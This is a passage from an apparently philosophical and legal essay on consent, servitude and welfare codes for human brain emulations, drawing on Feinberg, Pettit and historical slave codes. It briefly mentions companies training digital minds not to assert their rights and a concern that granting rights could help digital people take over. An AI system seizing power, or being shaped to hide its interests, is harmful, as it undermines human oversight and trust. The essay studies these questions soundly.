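The chosen copy's consent is harder to fault, since that copy understood the offer and accepted it for its own reasons. Employers also interview many people and hire one who says yes, but the other applicants go home, whereas the host can pause or delete the copies that refused. The chosen copy also doesn't know that 499 people with its memories and character turned the offer down. The objection would be much weaker if the host told it this, it still agreed, and the others kept running.

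Control of runtime can undermine consent most directly. Threatening to switch off an emulation unless it signs is like threatening a person with a gun, and the host can leave the threat unspoken because the emulation knows who controls the switch. The host can also reset an emulation that refuses and ask again, so that it never learns it has already refused. Emma's company finds that she does many clerical tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, and it keeps returning her to such states. If asked for extra work at that moment, she would answer as a rested person would, even though she had been working for years. Consent would be voluntary only if the emulation's running time did not depend on its answer.

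### One signature and a hundred copies

Suppose the bookkeeper signed a contract before her scan, agreeing to work for the company for ten years once her emulation was running. The company pays her family a fee, scans her brain and starts 100 copies, each of which remembers signing. If every copy owes ten years, the company gets a thousand years of work from one signed contract.

Whether the contract binds the copies seems to depend on whether any of them is the woman who signed. Philosophers have long argued about cases in which a mind moves to a new body, and Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, holds that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than those cases do. On one view, a person is a particular living body. If so, the bookkeeper is dead, and the copies are new people who seem to remember signing a contract that someone else signed. The contract then binds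 none of them, just as a mother's contract does not bind her children.

Psychological continuity theories hold that a person goes on existing where her memories and personality do. The draft paper *Identity and the Copying of Minds* (Pruss, 2006) gives the usual version, on which a person survives the copying of her mind into another brain if her own brain is destroyed and nobody makes any other copies. Other copies are ruled out because two separate people cannot both be identical to one earlier person. A single emulation would then be the bookkeeper and would owe the ten years, but if there were 100 copies, none would be her and none would owe anything. Oddly, the company could end its worker's obligation by accidentally starting a second copy, and an emulation three years into its service would be free as soon as somebody duplicated it.

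Other philosophers drop the condition and hold that the original's relation to each copy is the same, in every way that matters, as her relation to her own later self would have been. On this view, each copy inherits her promise. But she promised ten years of one person's work, so it would be fairer to treat the contract as a single obligation that the copies share, at about five weeks of work each.

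Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, treat identity after uploading as a social construction. If that is right, no hidden fact about the copies determines who counts as the signatory. A court or parliament would have to decide, much as it decides who inherits a debt, and could ask which rule treats the copies fairly.

A court can decide whether the company may make the copies work without choosing among these views. Even if all 100 are the bookkeeper, she agreed to a job without knowing about the copying, and a living employee who abandons a ten-year contract may owe compensation but can leave. The views matter more for financial questions, such as whether anyone has to repay the fee. If she had known about the copying and agreed to exactly 100 copies, her consent would have been better informed, but each copy could still withdraw it.

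A company that copies an emulation would have to ask each copy for consent once it was running. If 60 of 100 copies accept and 40 refuse, the 60 cannot consent for the 40, just as one identical twin cannot consent for the other. In their 2015 defence of AI rights, Schwitzgebel and Garza report a suggestion that beings made to be duplicated might have a weaker sense of the boundaries between selves, and that an ethics that readily sacrifices one for another might suit them better. But emulations of human brains would start with an ordinary human sense of self, so the suggestion gives the company no reason to treat 100 copies as a single worker.

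The company may complain that nobody will pay for scans if the copies can resign on their first day. Petersen considers a similar worry, that an expensive robot servant might leave. He suspects people could pay to have such a robot made without owning it, as they pay an obstetrician to help deliver a baby.

### The willing servant

Petersen's robot is an example in a wider dispute about whether it is wrong to create a person who wants to serve. The robot is fully a person and gets from clean laundry the kind of pleasure humans get from sex. In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes people to order, and asks which of its buttons we may press. His defence of the laundry button has five main steps.

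1. Slavery requires forcing somebody to work against their will.
2. A maker could design a person from scratch to want to do laundry, and nobody would then be forcing that person.
3. It is wrong to use a person merely as a means, but we may benefit from what a person does if we also respect that person's own ends. Clean laundry is one of the robot's own ends.
4. Desires that come from a designer leave a person as free as desires that come from evolution. The robot could reflect on its love of laundry and give it up, though this might be as hard as giving up food. Making it continue after that would be slavery.
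5. Pressing the button harms nobody. Without the love of laundry there would have been a different person or no person, and adding a contented life to the world is not wrong, even if better lives are possible.

Petersen is not certain of this. He sometimes feels that there is something "ethically fishy" about it, but he gives the feeling little weight because gut reactions to beings unlike ourselves have a poor record.

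Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reject the third and fourth steps. They discuss Douglas Adams's talking cow, which cheerfully offers itself to diners as steak. The cow wants to die, and nobody is forcing it. But it is the diners' equal and treats its own life as worth less than their dinner, which they blame on its makers. Their Self-Respect Design Policy therefore requires any AI with human-level moral status to have an appropriate appreciation of its own value.

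Schwitzgebel and Garza's second principle, the Value-Openness Design Policy, would give any AI that can reflect on its values an extended opportunity to explore and change them. In their example, Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose makers install in it a longing to dive into the Sun for science, and it sets off with its first thought. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, gradually becomes a solar scientist and makes the same dive with the same joy. They argue that only Second Probe fully owns its choice, because it had time to try out other values.

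Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, focuses on the character an AI ends up with rather than how it acquired it. His example of self-respecting service is a cafeteria custodian at his university who has kept the job since the 1980s because it suits him. A robot could choose the same life for the same reasons and respect itself, but such a robot would quit if conditions turned bad. A servant designed never to want to quit lacks this self-respect, even if it is happy.

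To set aside nearly all other objections to servitude, Bales imagines servants who enjoy their work, may leave at any time and never have to do anything immoral, and whose makers overwrote no earlier desires. He still finds two faults. First, a servant that wants whatever its master wants has no independent desires, since it wants to cook only because somebody else wants to eat. Second, its makers gave it those desires for their own benefit, which Bales regards as a failure to respect its agency. Against the fifth step, he argues that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, as in the restaurant example. He also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child would rather exist than not.

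The first fault is less clear in Petersen's best example, because a robot that loves laundry for its own sake is not borrowing anybody's desires. Bales has to rely mainly on the second fault there, and so has to assume that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships. He admits that this assumption is controversial. Someone who thinks only a person's present state of mind matters can still side with Petersen.

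Petersen's defence covers only people designed from scratch, so it gives a host much less help than the host might expect. He calls changing an existing person's desires into servile ones against that person's will "uncontroversially wrong". An emulation already has desires from a human life, so editing it to love bookkeeping is the case he excludes. The host might reply that it created a new person by editing the stored scan before running it, when nobody was there to object. Even then, it would have built that person, for its own profit, from the memories of somebody who wanted other things. Bales's second fault would apply, and so would any refusal the original person had left.

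By contrast, unedited emulations could meet Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard fairly easily. The original person's childhood, jobs and changes of mind give them the history that Sun Probe lacks. An emulated bookkeeper who likes accounts may therefore choose to keep doing them, provided that it can also change its mind.

The case is harder if hosts buy scans only from unusually obedient people. Each emulation's values would come from its own past, yet it would exist because those values were convenient for the host. Bales discusses the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to her husband that she chooses her clothes, her guests and the times they make love to please him. Bales thinks her servility impairs her autonomy. The law still lets such a woman make her own decisions, and it would be strange to take that power from her emulation. It would make more sense to restrict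 the host, by limiting how it selects scans and guaranteeing each emulation a real chance to leave.

Chomanski argues that creating willing AI servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral, but that criminal law should not prevent it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. This argument concerns new beings, whereas a ban on editing emulated persons without their consent would protect people who already have values of their own. Petersen's defence of servitude gives no reason to oppose such a ban.

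## Does a welfare code protect emulated persons or demean them?

A critic of the emulated bookkeeper's position under a welfare code might object that the code leaves too much out, that it is insulting because it treats a person as something to look after, or that it delays rights because politicians who have passed it will think the problem solved. Each objection could be true without the others, though people easily confuse them. A law on fire exits, for example, leaves out most of a worker's interests but insults nobody. Even an insulting code might bring rights sooner, by getting the public used to the idea that emulations matter.

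It is easiest to show that a welfare code is insufficient. When campaigners asked New York's courts to free an elephant called Happy from the Bronx Zoo, they did not dispute that the zoo complied with every law on elephant care, as the New York Court of Appeals noted in its 2022 decision. They objected to her captivity, and the bookkeeper's complaint is of the same kind. Legislators could close many of the gaps by adding rules on, for instance, wages and edits. But the insult would remain if only an inspector, and not the emulation, could enforce the rules.

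### The charge of disrespect

The charge that a code is insulting has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An emulated person can make claims on others.
2. A welfare code gives it no claims, only care that other people enforce.
3. A law that treats someone who can make claims only as an object of care denies that person's standing as an equal.
4. Denying people that standing wrongs them, even if they are comfortable.
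5. A welfare code therefore wrongs emulated persons even when every host obeys it.

The first two premises are easy to accept if the code copies animal law. The controversial step is that caring for someone without giving them claims denies their standing. The best-known argument for it is in Joel Feinberg's paper *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), which imagines a place called Nowheresville. Its people are as kind as human beings can be, and they have duties, reward good work and keep their contracts, but ordinary people have no rights against one another. Drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it, so when two cars collide, the injured driver has no grievance against the careless one. Both parties to a contract owe their performance to a sovereign, who holds all the rights. Feinberg compares this to a small boy who kicks his brother. The boy will happily apologise to his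 father, but he resents apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting his brother is someone he can wrong.

A host under a welfare code is in much the same position as the boy. If it neglects the emulation, it answers to the inspector and pays a fine to the state, but it never has to answer to the emulation.

According to Feinberg, Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can point out the debt, but only Jones or his representative can demand the money. Jones can also release Smith from paying. Feinberg suggests that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims", and that respecting people means thinking of them as potential makers of claims. If he is right, a parliament fails to respect an emulation when it knows the emulation can make claims but allows it none, even if the emulation receives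 generous care.

Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of notes from a class on Feinberg, suggests that being able to criticise others might be enough for self-respect. An emulated bookkeeper could criticise its host, and it need not think less of itself if the host took no notice. Feinberg also allows for moral rights, which people have when moral principles call for others to recognise their claims, whatever the law provides. The bookkeeper could therefore insist that it had a moral right to leave, as dissidents do under governments that recognise few rights. But a host is free to ignore criticism, whereas a valid legal claim obliges it to act. So the charge that a welfare code demeans emulated persons is stronger as a complaint about how the law treats them than as a prediction about how they will feel.

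### The kindly master

An argument related to Feinberg's concerns the power the host keeps over the emulation. It starts from a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave does more or less as he likes. In an interview, the philosopher Philip Pettit explains that the Romans still thought this slave unfree, because he could do as he liked only while his master allowed it (Mounk and Pettit, in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*). Pettit's later example is the British Parliament, which repealed the Stamp Act in the 1760s but declared that it could tax the American colonists whenever it wished. The colonists therefore still had a master, even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

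Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination as living under somebody who can interfere at will in one's choices. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A host could do all of this to an emulation that wanted to resign. For example, the host could block the emulation's messages, require it to be paused for a year if it resigned, or show it forged news of what happens to emulations that leave. By Pettit's definition, a host that has done none of these things in ten years still dominates the emulation, because it could start at any time.

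This argument counts most strongly against relying on a host's kindness without any legal protection. A welfare code does restrict the host, which can no longer inflict pain or cut the emulation's running hours as it pleases. Pettit thinks people have enough security when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and that social pressure can provide some of that security. But a code leaves the host in control of the emulation's work, its memory and where it runs. Control over these comes close to what Pettit calls basic liberties, which include managing one's own affairs, moving home and making contracts. An emulation whose host can lawfully reset it still has good reason to be deferential.

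A welfare code would also depend on officials. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the people who write and enforce protective rules are no more reliably just than those who build emulations. Republicans in Pettit's tradition answer that citizens must be able to contest official decisions, but Chomanski doubts that voters would know or care enough to do so for emulations. Emulated persons would know and care enough to contest decisions themselves if the law let them.

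Chomanski's own test case gives some reason to doubt that unused power wrongs anybody. A genie offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but only with an indestructible implant that lets a man called Balthasar alter her personality or kill her by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if he lives in a world where everyone always does what justice requires. This seems right, since the child would otherwise have no life at all. But it doesn't follow that Balthasar may keep the controls once she is grown up and could hold them herself. An emulation's host could often give it the equivalent controls, such as the encryption keys to its data, so the host would need a reason to keep them.

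Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, argues instead that a master, however kindly, always interferes with his slave. A prisoner who sits still all day is confined even though he never touches the walls, and Goldwater thinks owning a slave constrains the slave in the same way. On this view, the host constantly interferes with the bookkeeper, because the law behind the host's ownership always prevents the bookkeeper from leaving. Pettit and Goldwater disagree about what freedom is, but an emulated person under an animal-style code would be unfree on either account.

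Being unfree is different from being insulted. Pettit contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, or ranking as somebody's inferior. A person can be dominated without knowing it, as an emulation would be if its host had a secret means of editing it. Subordination, on Kolodny's account, exists only where the people involved register the difference in power, for example because the stronger welcomes it or the weaker submits. A considerate host who asked before every edit and accepted refusals could therefore remove much of the insult without ending the domination.

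But the host's manners could not change the law. Mounk recalls that John Stuart Mill wanted to renounce the powers English law gave him over his wife but could not, and that Mill thought the existence of those powers damaged the marriage. If the only statute protecting emulated persons were an animal code, everybody would know that the law classed them with animals.

### The case for a code

Defenders of a code can reply that human rights law contains welfare standards too. Article 25 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being. Dasović's *Article 25* reproduces the wording, which mentions food, clothing, housing, medical care and necessary social services, as well as security in unemployment, sickness and old age. The article covers much of the same ground as the Five Freedoms and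 adds "special care and assistance" for mothers and children. People do not usually find this demeaning, so requiring a host to supply electricity and repairs cannot be what insults an emulated person. If there is an insult, it comes from making such standards the person's only protection and leaving their enforcement to others.

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg describes a right as a claim to something and against someone. In a very poor country there may be nobody with a duty to provide the missing food or schooling, so he is willing to call such needs rights only in a special "manifesto sense". It is much easier to identify who has a duty to meet an emulation's needs, because its host controls the hardware and may well have chosen to start the emulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that people who create artificial minds would probably owe them more than they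 owe strangers, as parents do their children. The rules on running time and repair could therefore become full claim rights if the law let the emulation enforce them.

Until then, a code has advantages. One, which Tait saw in a welfare framework for AI, is that a parliament need not settle personhood first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans who wrong them, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over, by giving them more legitimate power. This is a reason for caution about giving votes to beings that can be copied, but not for delaying a ban on torture, which legislators who fear emulations could still support.

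A code also binds the host even if no one complains. Feinberg notes that if the criminal law backs up a claim right, the person with the duty must obey the law even if the right-holder is willing to forget the matter. This matters for emulations because a host could threaten to stop running them unless they waived their rights.

Some emulations could not safely complain, or would no longer want to. Caviola and Saad mention that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to assert rights, so as to avoid regulators and public controversy. An emulation's host could edit out its resentment. A right that takes effect only when its holder complains would then be useless, but an inspector who checked the edit records might discover the change.

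Other duties must apply before an emulated person exists and can complain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum standards for the kinds of minds people may create, and a possible ban on attempts to simulate living people without their consent. A damaged scan that would wake up in agony cannot object beforehand, so only a rule binding the laboratory can prevent its being run.

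All of this assumes that inspectors do their work. Chomanski reports several studies in which investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and notes that the main American animal welfare law excludes most of the rats and mice used in research. An emulated person who could contact the inspector directly would give much better information than an occasional visit, so the argument that a code protects emulations also supports letting them complain.

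### Three hard cases

Suppose the bookkeeper could choose which country to run in. One recognises emulations as persons, but its courts take years and the host controls an emulation's only means of contacting a lawyer. Another does not recognise emulations as persons, but has a strict welfare code with surprise inspections and heavy fines. The bookkeeper might sensibly choose the country with the code. Feinberg himself thought that a right its holder could not claim would be very imperfect.

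It would be patronising to tell the bookkeeper that it had chosen to be insulted, since it had judged its own situation and picked the safer country. But its choice would not make that country's law respectful. Pettit argues that signing a contract does not make it acceptable for one party to dominate the other, and the same applies here. The bookkeeper might also change its mind if the first country reformed its courts, and an animal-style code would not let it move. Taking its preference seriously would therefore require at least one claim right, the right to leave.

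In the second case, the legislature will pass either a welfare act or nothing. The charge that the act is disrespectful gives little reason to vote against it, because without it emulated persons would be property, an even lower status. A legislator who regards them as equals can support the act as the best available and say so in the debate. The more serious reason to vote against it is that it might delay human rights protection.

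The longest delay worth accepting depends on how much harm the act prevents. Suppose that rights would arrive in T years without the act, and that the act prevents a fraction f of each year's harm but postpones rights by D years. The act then reduces total harm if (1 − f)(T + D) is less than T, which means that D must be less than fT/(1 − f). If rights were twenty years away and the act halved the harm, it would be worth passing if it delayed rights by less than twenty years. If it prevented only a fifth of the harm, the limit would be five years.

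That calculation assumes a constant number of emulations, which is unlikely because people can copy them. If the number doubled every year, most of the harm would occur in the last years before rights arrived, and an act that halved the harm would justify a delay of only about one year. The formula also puts every kind of harm on one scale, so it can't represent the view that some wrongs should not be traded off against other harms. But it gives a reason to worry more about delay with emulations than with slower-growing populations. An act might also bring rights sooner by putting emulations' testimony on public record. Slave codes, which restricted some cruelty and left ownership in place, are a discouraging precedent, but whether reform generally delays abolition is a disputed empirical question.

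In the third case, the code later becomes a reason to refuse rights. Something close to this happened to Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him in Gloversville, New York. Campaigners sought a writ of habeas corpus, which is used to challenge unlawful detention. They conceded that the owners had complied with the statutes on keeping wild animals, but argued that the statutes were inappropriate. The New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, refused the writ in *The People ex rel. The Nonhuman Rights Project v Lavery* (2014). It added that this did not leave animals "defenseless", and listed the state's laws against torture, unjustifiable killing, abandonment and cruel transport.

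The court's main ground was that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. It mentioned the welfare laws afterwards, as reassurance, so there is little reason to think that Tommy would have won without them. An emulated person could sign contracts, pay taxes and stand trial, so the argument from duties would count in its favour. But the court also had to explain why humans who cannot bear duties still have rights, and it answered that human beings collectively can. A hostile judge could use that answer to confine rights to biological humans, and cite the emulation code as evidence that nobody had been left unprotected.

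Drafters could make this harder. The act could state that neither its existence nor a host's compliance with it has any bearing on whether an emulation is a legal person. It could require the legislature to reconsider personhood by a fixed date. This would be safer than an expiry date, because the protections would stay in force if the legislature did nothing. The act could also let emulated persons start proceedings themselves and give them a channel to the inspector that the host cannot monitor or cut. The right to start proceedings would make the second premise of the charge false, since the emulation would have a claim against its host.

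## What did slave codes protect, and what did they leave in place?

Slave codes show what happens when lawmakers set standards of care for people who could have used a right to sue. Animal welfare law cannot show this, because animals could never have used such a right. From the seventeenth century, European crowns and colonial assemblies regulated how masters fed, clothed and punished people who were capable of speaking, planning and giving evidence. The same statutes confirmed that the masters owned these people.

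### Barbados in 1661

The assembly of Barbados passed the first comprehensive slave code in the English colonies. In the preamble, transcribed in UNB Libraries' *Barbados 1661*, the assembly rejected leaving slaves to the "Arbitrary cruel and outrageous wills" of bad masters. It meant to protect them as it protected other "goods and chattles", and somewhat further because they were men, so it recognized that they were human while still classing them as property.

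Enslaved people received very little protection. Masters had to give them clothes once a year, drawers and caps for men and petticoats for women, but no clause required masters to feed them. The provost marshal had to feed the runaways in his custody, but if one died of hunger, he was accountable to the owner.

The assembly set fines in pounds of sugar, and the amounts show its priorities. A master broke no law if a slave died while he was punishing them for an offence. If he killed one of his own slaves out of deliberate cruelty, he owed 3,000 pounds. A planter who kept too few Christian servants owed the same amount, and owed it again every three months until he complied. Anyone who harboured a runaway and failed to give him up within six days owed the owner 10,000 pounds.

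### The Code Noir

Louis XIV's edict of 1685 for the French Caribbean, known as the Code Noir, gave slaves much more. The French text appears in *Le Code Noir, ou Recueil des Reglemens rendus jusqu'à present*, a collection of colonial laws printed in 1742. Its main protections were these:

- *Food and clothing (articles 22 to 25).* Each week, masters had to give every slave aged ten or over two and a half pots of manioc flour, or three cassava loaves, with two pounds of salt beef or three of fish. Younger children got half. Each slave also received two suits of cloth a year, or the material for them. Masters could not substitute cane brandy for food, or a free day on which slaves worked to feed themselves.
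- *Complaint (article 26).* Slaves whose masters neglected or brutalised them could take a written complaint to the king's attorney, who would prosecute at no cost to them. He could also act on information from anyone else.
- *Old age and sickness (article 27).* Masters had to maintain slaves who could no longer work. If a master abandoned one, the hospital took the slave in and the master paid six sols a day.
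- *Punishment (articles 42 and 43).* Masters could chain slaves and beat them with rods or cords, but could not torture or mutilate them. Royal officers had to prosecute any master who killed a slave.
- *Families (article 47).* Nobody could sell a husband, wife and young children separately if they all had the same master.

On paper, article 26 is in one respect better than the animal-style code for the emulated bookkeeper, which gave it no way to start a case. But other articles undid much of what it offered. Under article 30, a judge who heard a slave's evidence could use it only to find other evidence, and could not draw even a presumption from it. Article 31 barred slaves from being parties to a lawsuit. In other printings of the edict, the master has the right to seek redress for outrages against a slave. Article 28 gave the master everything a slave earned or received as a gift.

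Article 44 of the Code Noir classed slaves as movable property ("We declare Slaves to be movables", in the English wording of Canadian Mysteries' *The status of slaves*), so heirs could divide them like furniture. Article 12, included in the National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir" (The Black Code)*, gave a slave mother's children to her master. A slave who struck the master in the face, or who ran away for a month on three occasions, faced death.

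The articles on rations and beatings regulated how an owner maintained and disciplined his slaves, and were compatible with article 44, which guaranteed that the slaves remained his. A government could want both kinds of rule, because starving slaves might rebel, steal or die, which would harm the colony.

In 1788, fourteen slaves from Nicolas Lejeune's coffee plantation in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, told the authorities that he had killed four people he suspected of poisoning and was torturing two women. Investigators found both women in chains with burned legs, and both soon died. The supposed poison was tobacco and rat droppings. But seven white witnesses spoke for Lejeune, and neighbouring planters asked the court to give each complainant fifty lashes. The governor and his fellow administrator wrote to Paris that the colony's safety seemed to depend on an acquittal, and the judges acquitted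 him.

### British attempts to do better

The Leeward Islands act of 1798, which UNB Libraries also transcribe, has 52 clauses and is far more detailed. The legislators hoped that if slaves lived longer and had more children, the islands would gradually need fewer captives from Africa. Masters had to give each slave nine pints of corn a week, or an equivalent, with salted fish. Slaves got half an hour for breakfast and two hours at noon, and outside the harvest they could not start work before 5 a.m. or finish after 7 p.m. Every estate had to have a hospital and regular doctor's visits. If a slave died suddenly without having recently seen a doctor, a coroner held an inquest. Anyone who murdered a slave was to be tried as if the victim had been white.

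The preamble offered protection only so far as it was consistent with "good order, discipline and obedience". For example, a justice of the peace could order the removal of a spiked iron collar from a slave's neck, unless the owner needed it to stop the slave escaping. Merchants had hesitated to sell food on credit to indebted planters, so the act gave them first claim on the planters' slaves, whom they could seize and sell to recover the price of food those slaves had eaten.

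Under the act, a court that convicted an owner of cruelty could order the marshal to sell the slave to someone else, but it could not set the slave free. The proceeds went to any creditor with a prior claim and otherwise to the convicted owner.

Enforcement depended heavily on owners. Each had to swear in court once a year that he had distributed the full rations, and the justices of the peace who decided whether a report of cruelty was plausible enough to investigate often owned slaves. In 1810, Edward Huggins had a group of his slaves flogged in the public marketplace on Nevis, one of them with 365 lashes. A jury acquitted him even though there were plenty of free witnesses, so the ban on slave testimony cannot explain the verdict. In a rare exception a year later, Arthur Hodge was hanged on Tortola for flogging a man named Prosper to death. The court convicted him largely on the evidence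 of a free woman of colour and a white former manager.

The British government tried to reduce this dependence on planters. Its 1824 order for Trinidad created a Protector of Slaves, an official who had to receive complaints and help slaves in court. The idea had French precedents. On Mauritius, the king's attorney had served as protector under letters patent of 1723, according to an island ordinance held by UNB Libraries. Britain extended the office to its other crown colonies, which London governed directly. UK Parliament's *Condition of the Slaves in the West* prints the 1830 order that put a protector in each of them.

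Berbice, a colony in what is now Guyana, adopted its version in 1826, as detailed in UNB Libraries' *An Ordinance for Promoting the Religious Instruction*. The Protector earned 14,250 guilders a year. He could not own a plantation or any slave who worked on one, lend money against either, or act as a planter's agent or executor. He could sue on a slave's behalf over a claim to freedom or property if he thought the case was good. Owners could no longer flog women or give a man more than 25 lashes. They had to wait until the next day to flog a man, and a free person or six slaves had to be there to watch. Drivers could not carry whips in the fields.

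The ordinance's drafters understood why earlier laws had failed, but they left gaps. The Protector could still own household slaves. The ordinance did not require his assistants, the district magistrates, to give up their plantations, and the governor could appoint a slave owner as the Protector's deputy if no one else suitable was available. The ordinance replaced flogging for women with stocks, handcuffs, solitary confinement and tin collars.

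Enslaved people used these offices. Burnard (2018), in *A voice for slaves*, studies the complaints that women brought to the fiscal, the Berbice official who heard them before the Protector's time, and argues that the women had clear expectations about which demands were fair. In many cases, an owner overworked a woman and punished her, sometimes by withholding food or clothing, and she complained. The fiscal might send the owner a written reprimand or, in an extreme case, impose a fine, but he then told the woman to go back. In one case, he dismissed the complaints as "greatly exaggerated".

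### Why a court refused to go further

In *State v. Mann* (1829), North Carolina's supreme court explained why it would not protect slaves from their masters' violence. John Mann had hired a woman called Lydia from her owner for a year. When he began to punish her for a minor offence, she ran. He called on her to stop, then shot and wounded her when she did not. A jury convicted him of assault, but the supreme court overturned the verdict and held that a hirer had the same authority as an owner.

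Judge Thomas Ruffin rejected the comparison between a master and a parent or teacher. A parent or teacher may use moderate force, and a court can punish excess, because the purpose is the child's own good. Slavery, he argued, exists for the master's profit, and a slave who works for someone else's benefit has no reason of his own to obey. Ruffin concluded that the master's power "must be absolute to render the submission of the slave perfect". He thought that slaves who could appeal to a court would learn that this power had limits and would test them. He admitted that the conclusion was harsh, and left slaves to the protection of public opinion, legislation and their owners' self-interest.

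Ruffin overstated his case. Slaves in Berbice could complain to an official for years, and slavery did not collapse. Ruffin himself later accepted some limit on the master's power when he upheld a death sentence against a master who had tortured a slave to death. But he was right that allowing complaints conflicts with ownership, because an owner who may force someone to work for nothing will always have a reason to want fewer complaints.

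The host of an emulated person would need violence less than Mann did, since it could edit or reset a resentful worker. Hosts might therefore comply perfectly with a welfare code that, like the slave codes, focused on cruelty, while keeping complete control of their workers.

### How ownership got round the rules

Limits on testimony harmed enslaved people even when judges heard them. Lejeune's accusers testified, and investigators confirmed much of what they said, but the court did not have to give their testimony any weight. A court might treat an emulation's testimony the same way, with better reason, because its host could have altered its memories. If judges made this a fixed rule, a host could disqualify any witness by tampering with it. Judges could instead require hosts to keep secure records of every edit, and presume that the emulation is telling the truth if the records are missing.

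Officials who shared the owners' interests caused a different problem, as the Huggins verdict showed. The rule that barred the Protector from owning plantations is a good model. Inspectors of emulations, their deputies and their assistants should not own or rent emulations, or hold shares in a company that does. It would also be unwise to rely on a host's own certificate that it had supplied enough running time, because that certificate would be much like a planter's yearly oath about rations.

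The right to sell weakened even successful complaints. An owner could sell a slave who complained far away from friends and adult children, whom the Code Noir's rule on families did not cover, and the threat of sale alone could keep people quiet. A host could sell an emulation to a company in a country with no welfare code, and the transfer might take minutes. The host could also delete the emulation that complained, leaving no body for a coroner to examine.

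Selling an emulation to a kinder host, as the Leeward courts could do with slaves, would be a poor remedy. It would suit a neglected dog, which needs an owner. An emulated person who won its case could say where it wanted to run, and a court that sold it instead would repeat the original wrong.

### The 1926 definition

The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom somebody exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Because the definition covers a condition as well as a legal status, people can be slaves even in countries where nobody can legally own them. The definition covers an emulation only if the emulation is a "person" under the treaty. If it is, the rest of the test is easy to apply, because controlling an emulation involves many of the same powers as owning a person.

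| Power | Under slavery | Over an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Owners sold slaves as movable property | The host transfers the file to a buyer |
| Lending | Lydia's owner hired her out to Mann | The host rents the emulation to a client |
| Use as security | Food suppliers had first claim on a planter's slaves | The host borrows money against the emulation |
| Ownership of offspring | A mother's children belonged to her master | The host owns every copy |
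| Destruction | Most codes restricted killing, at least on paper | The host deletes the emulation or overwrites it |

Read literally, "any or all" is too broad, since football clubs transfer players and every employer directs someone's labour. But a player can refuse the move and can give up football. Similarly, a host that moved an emulation to another company's servers at the emulation's request would not be exercising a power of ownership. Nor would the technical ability to delete it be enough, since a hospital can switch off a patient's ventilator without owning the patient. The warning sign is that the host is allowed to sell, lend or delete the emulation without its agreement. A host that held legal title but never used these powers would be like the kindly master, and the treaty's reference to status seems to cover that case.

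The closest equivalent to copying among slave owners' powers was their claim to enslaved people's children, because in both cases the owner acquires a new worker without buying one. Copying is worse in one respect, since the new worker is an adult who remembers a free life and can start work at once. If the host treated the copy as property from the first second, the copy would have been enslaved for its entire separate existence.

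On this test, a host could follow every rule in the bookkeeper's welfare code and still be holding a slave, because the definition does not include food, rest or medical care.

### Where the comparison fails

Slavery in the Americas created a racial caste, and the law deliberately made slavery hereditary. The preamble to the Barbados slave code described Africans as "brutish", and the stigma outlasted slavery and affected people who had never been slaves. Emulations would have no common ancestry or homeland, and a rich person's emulation might begin life with more influence than most living people. A caste could still form, since anyone could class emulations together, but the racial history of slavery would not explain it.

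Traders captured or bought people and shipped them across the Atlantic in conditions that killed many of them. An emulation would start up on a computer, without being captured or shipped. The parallel with the slave trade is closer if somebody steals a scan or runs one against the wishes of the person who gave it.

That person may also have been willing, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but consent at the beginning does not rule out slavery later. In *R v Tang* (2008), Australia's High Court upheld slavery convictions against a Melbourne brothel owner, Wei Tang. Five women from Thailand had agreed to come and work in the sex industry, each with a debt of more than 40,000 Australian dollars to work off. The court looked at the control Tang had over them once they arrived. The original's agreement would be even weaker evidence that an emulation was not enslaved, since the emulation might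 refuse as soon as it woke.

The largest difference between slavery and the ownership of emulations is doubt about consciousness. Slave owners had no honest reason to doubt that the people they whipped could feel pain, and the laws were written on the assumption that they could. Some thoughtful people would doubt that emulations can. A host that bought an emulation sincerely believing it felt nothing would be less culpable than a slave trader, though the doubt would not make ownership harmless.

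Some people will find the comparison offensive. Millions of people endured slavery, their descendants live with its effects, and no human emulation exists. Racists also spent centuries comparing Black people with animals and tools, so comparing enslaved people with software, even sympathetically, could seem to continue that practice. There is also a risk of using their suffering merely to make a point about something else.

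These are good reasons to avoid using the word "slavery" as a slogan, and to say plainly that the comparison concerns legal powers and does not equate anyone's suffering. They are weaker reasons to ignore the codes, which are among the best evidence of how protection works when the protected person is also property. Ignoring the codes would also mean ignoring people like Lejeune's fourteen accusers, who understood the gap between the law and its enforcement especially well. Calling a company a slaveholder for pausing a program that nobody has reason to think is a person would still be glib, and the 1926 definition would not support the accusation.

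## Is the aim better treatment or an end to ownership?

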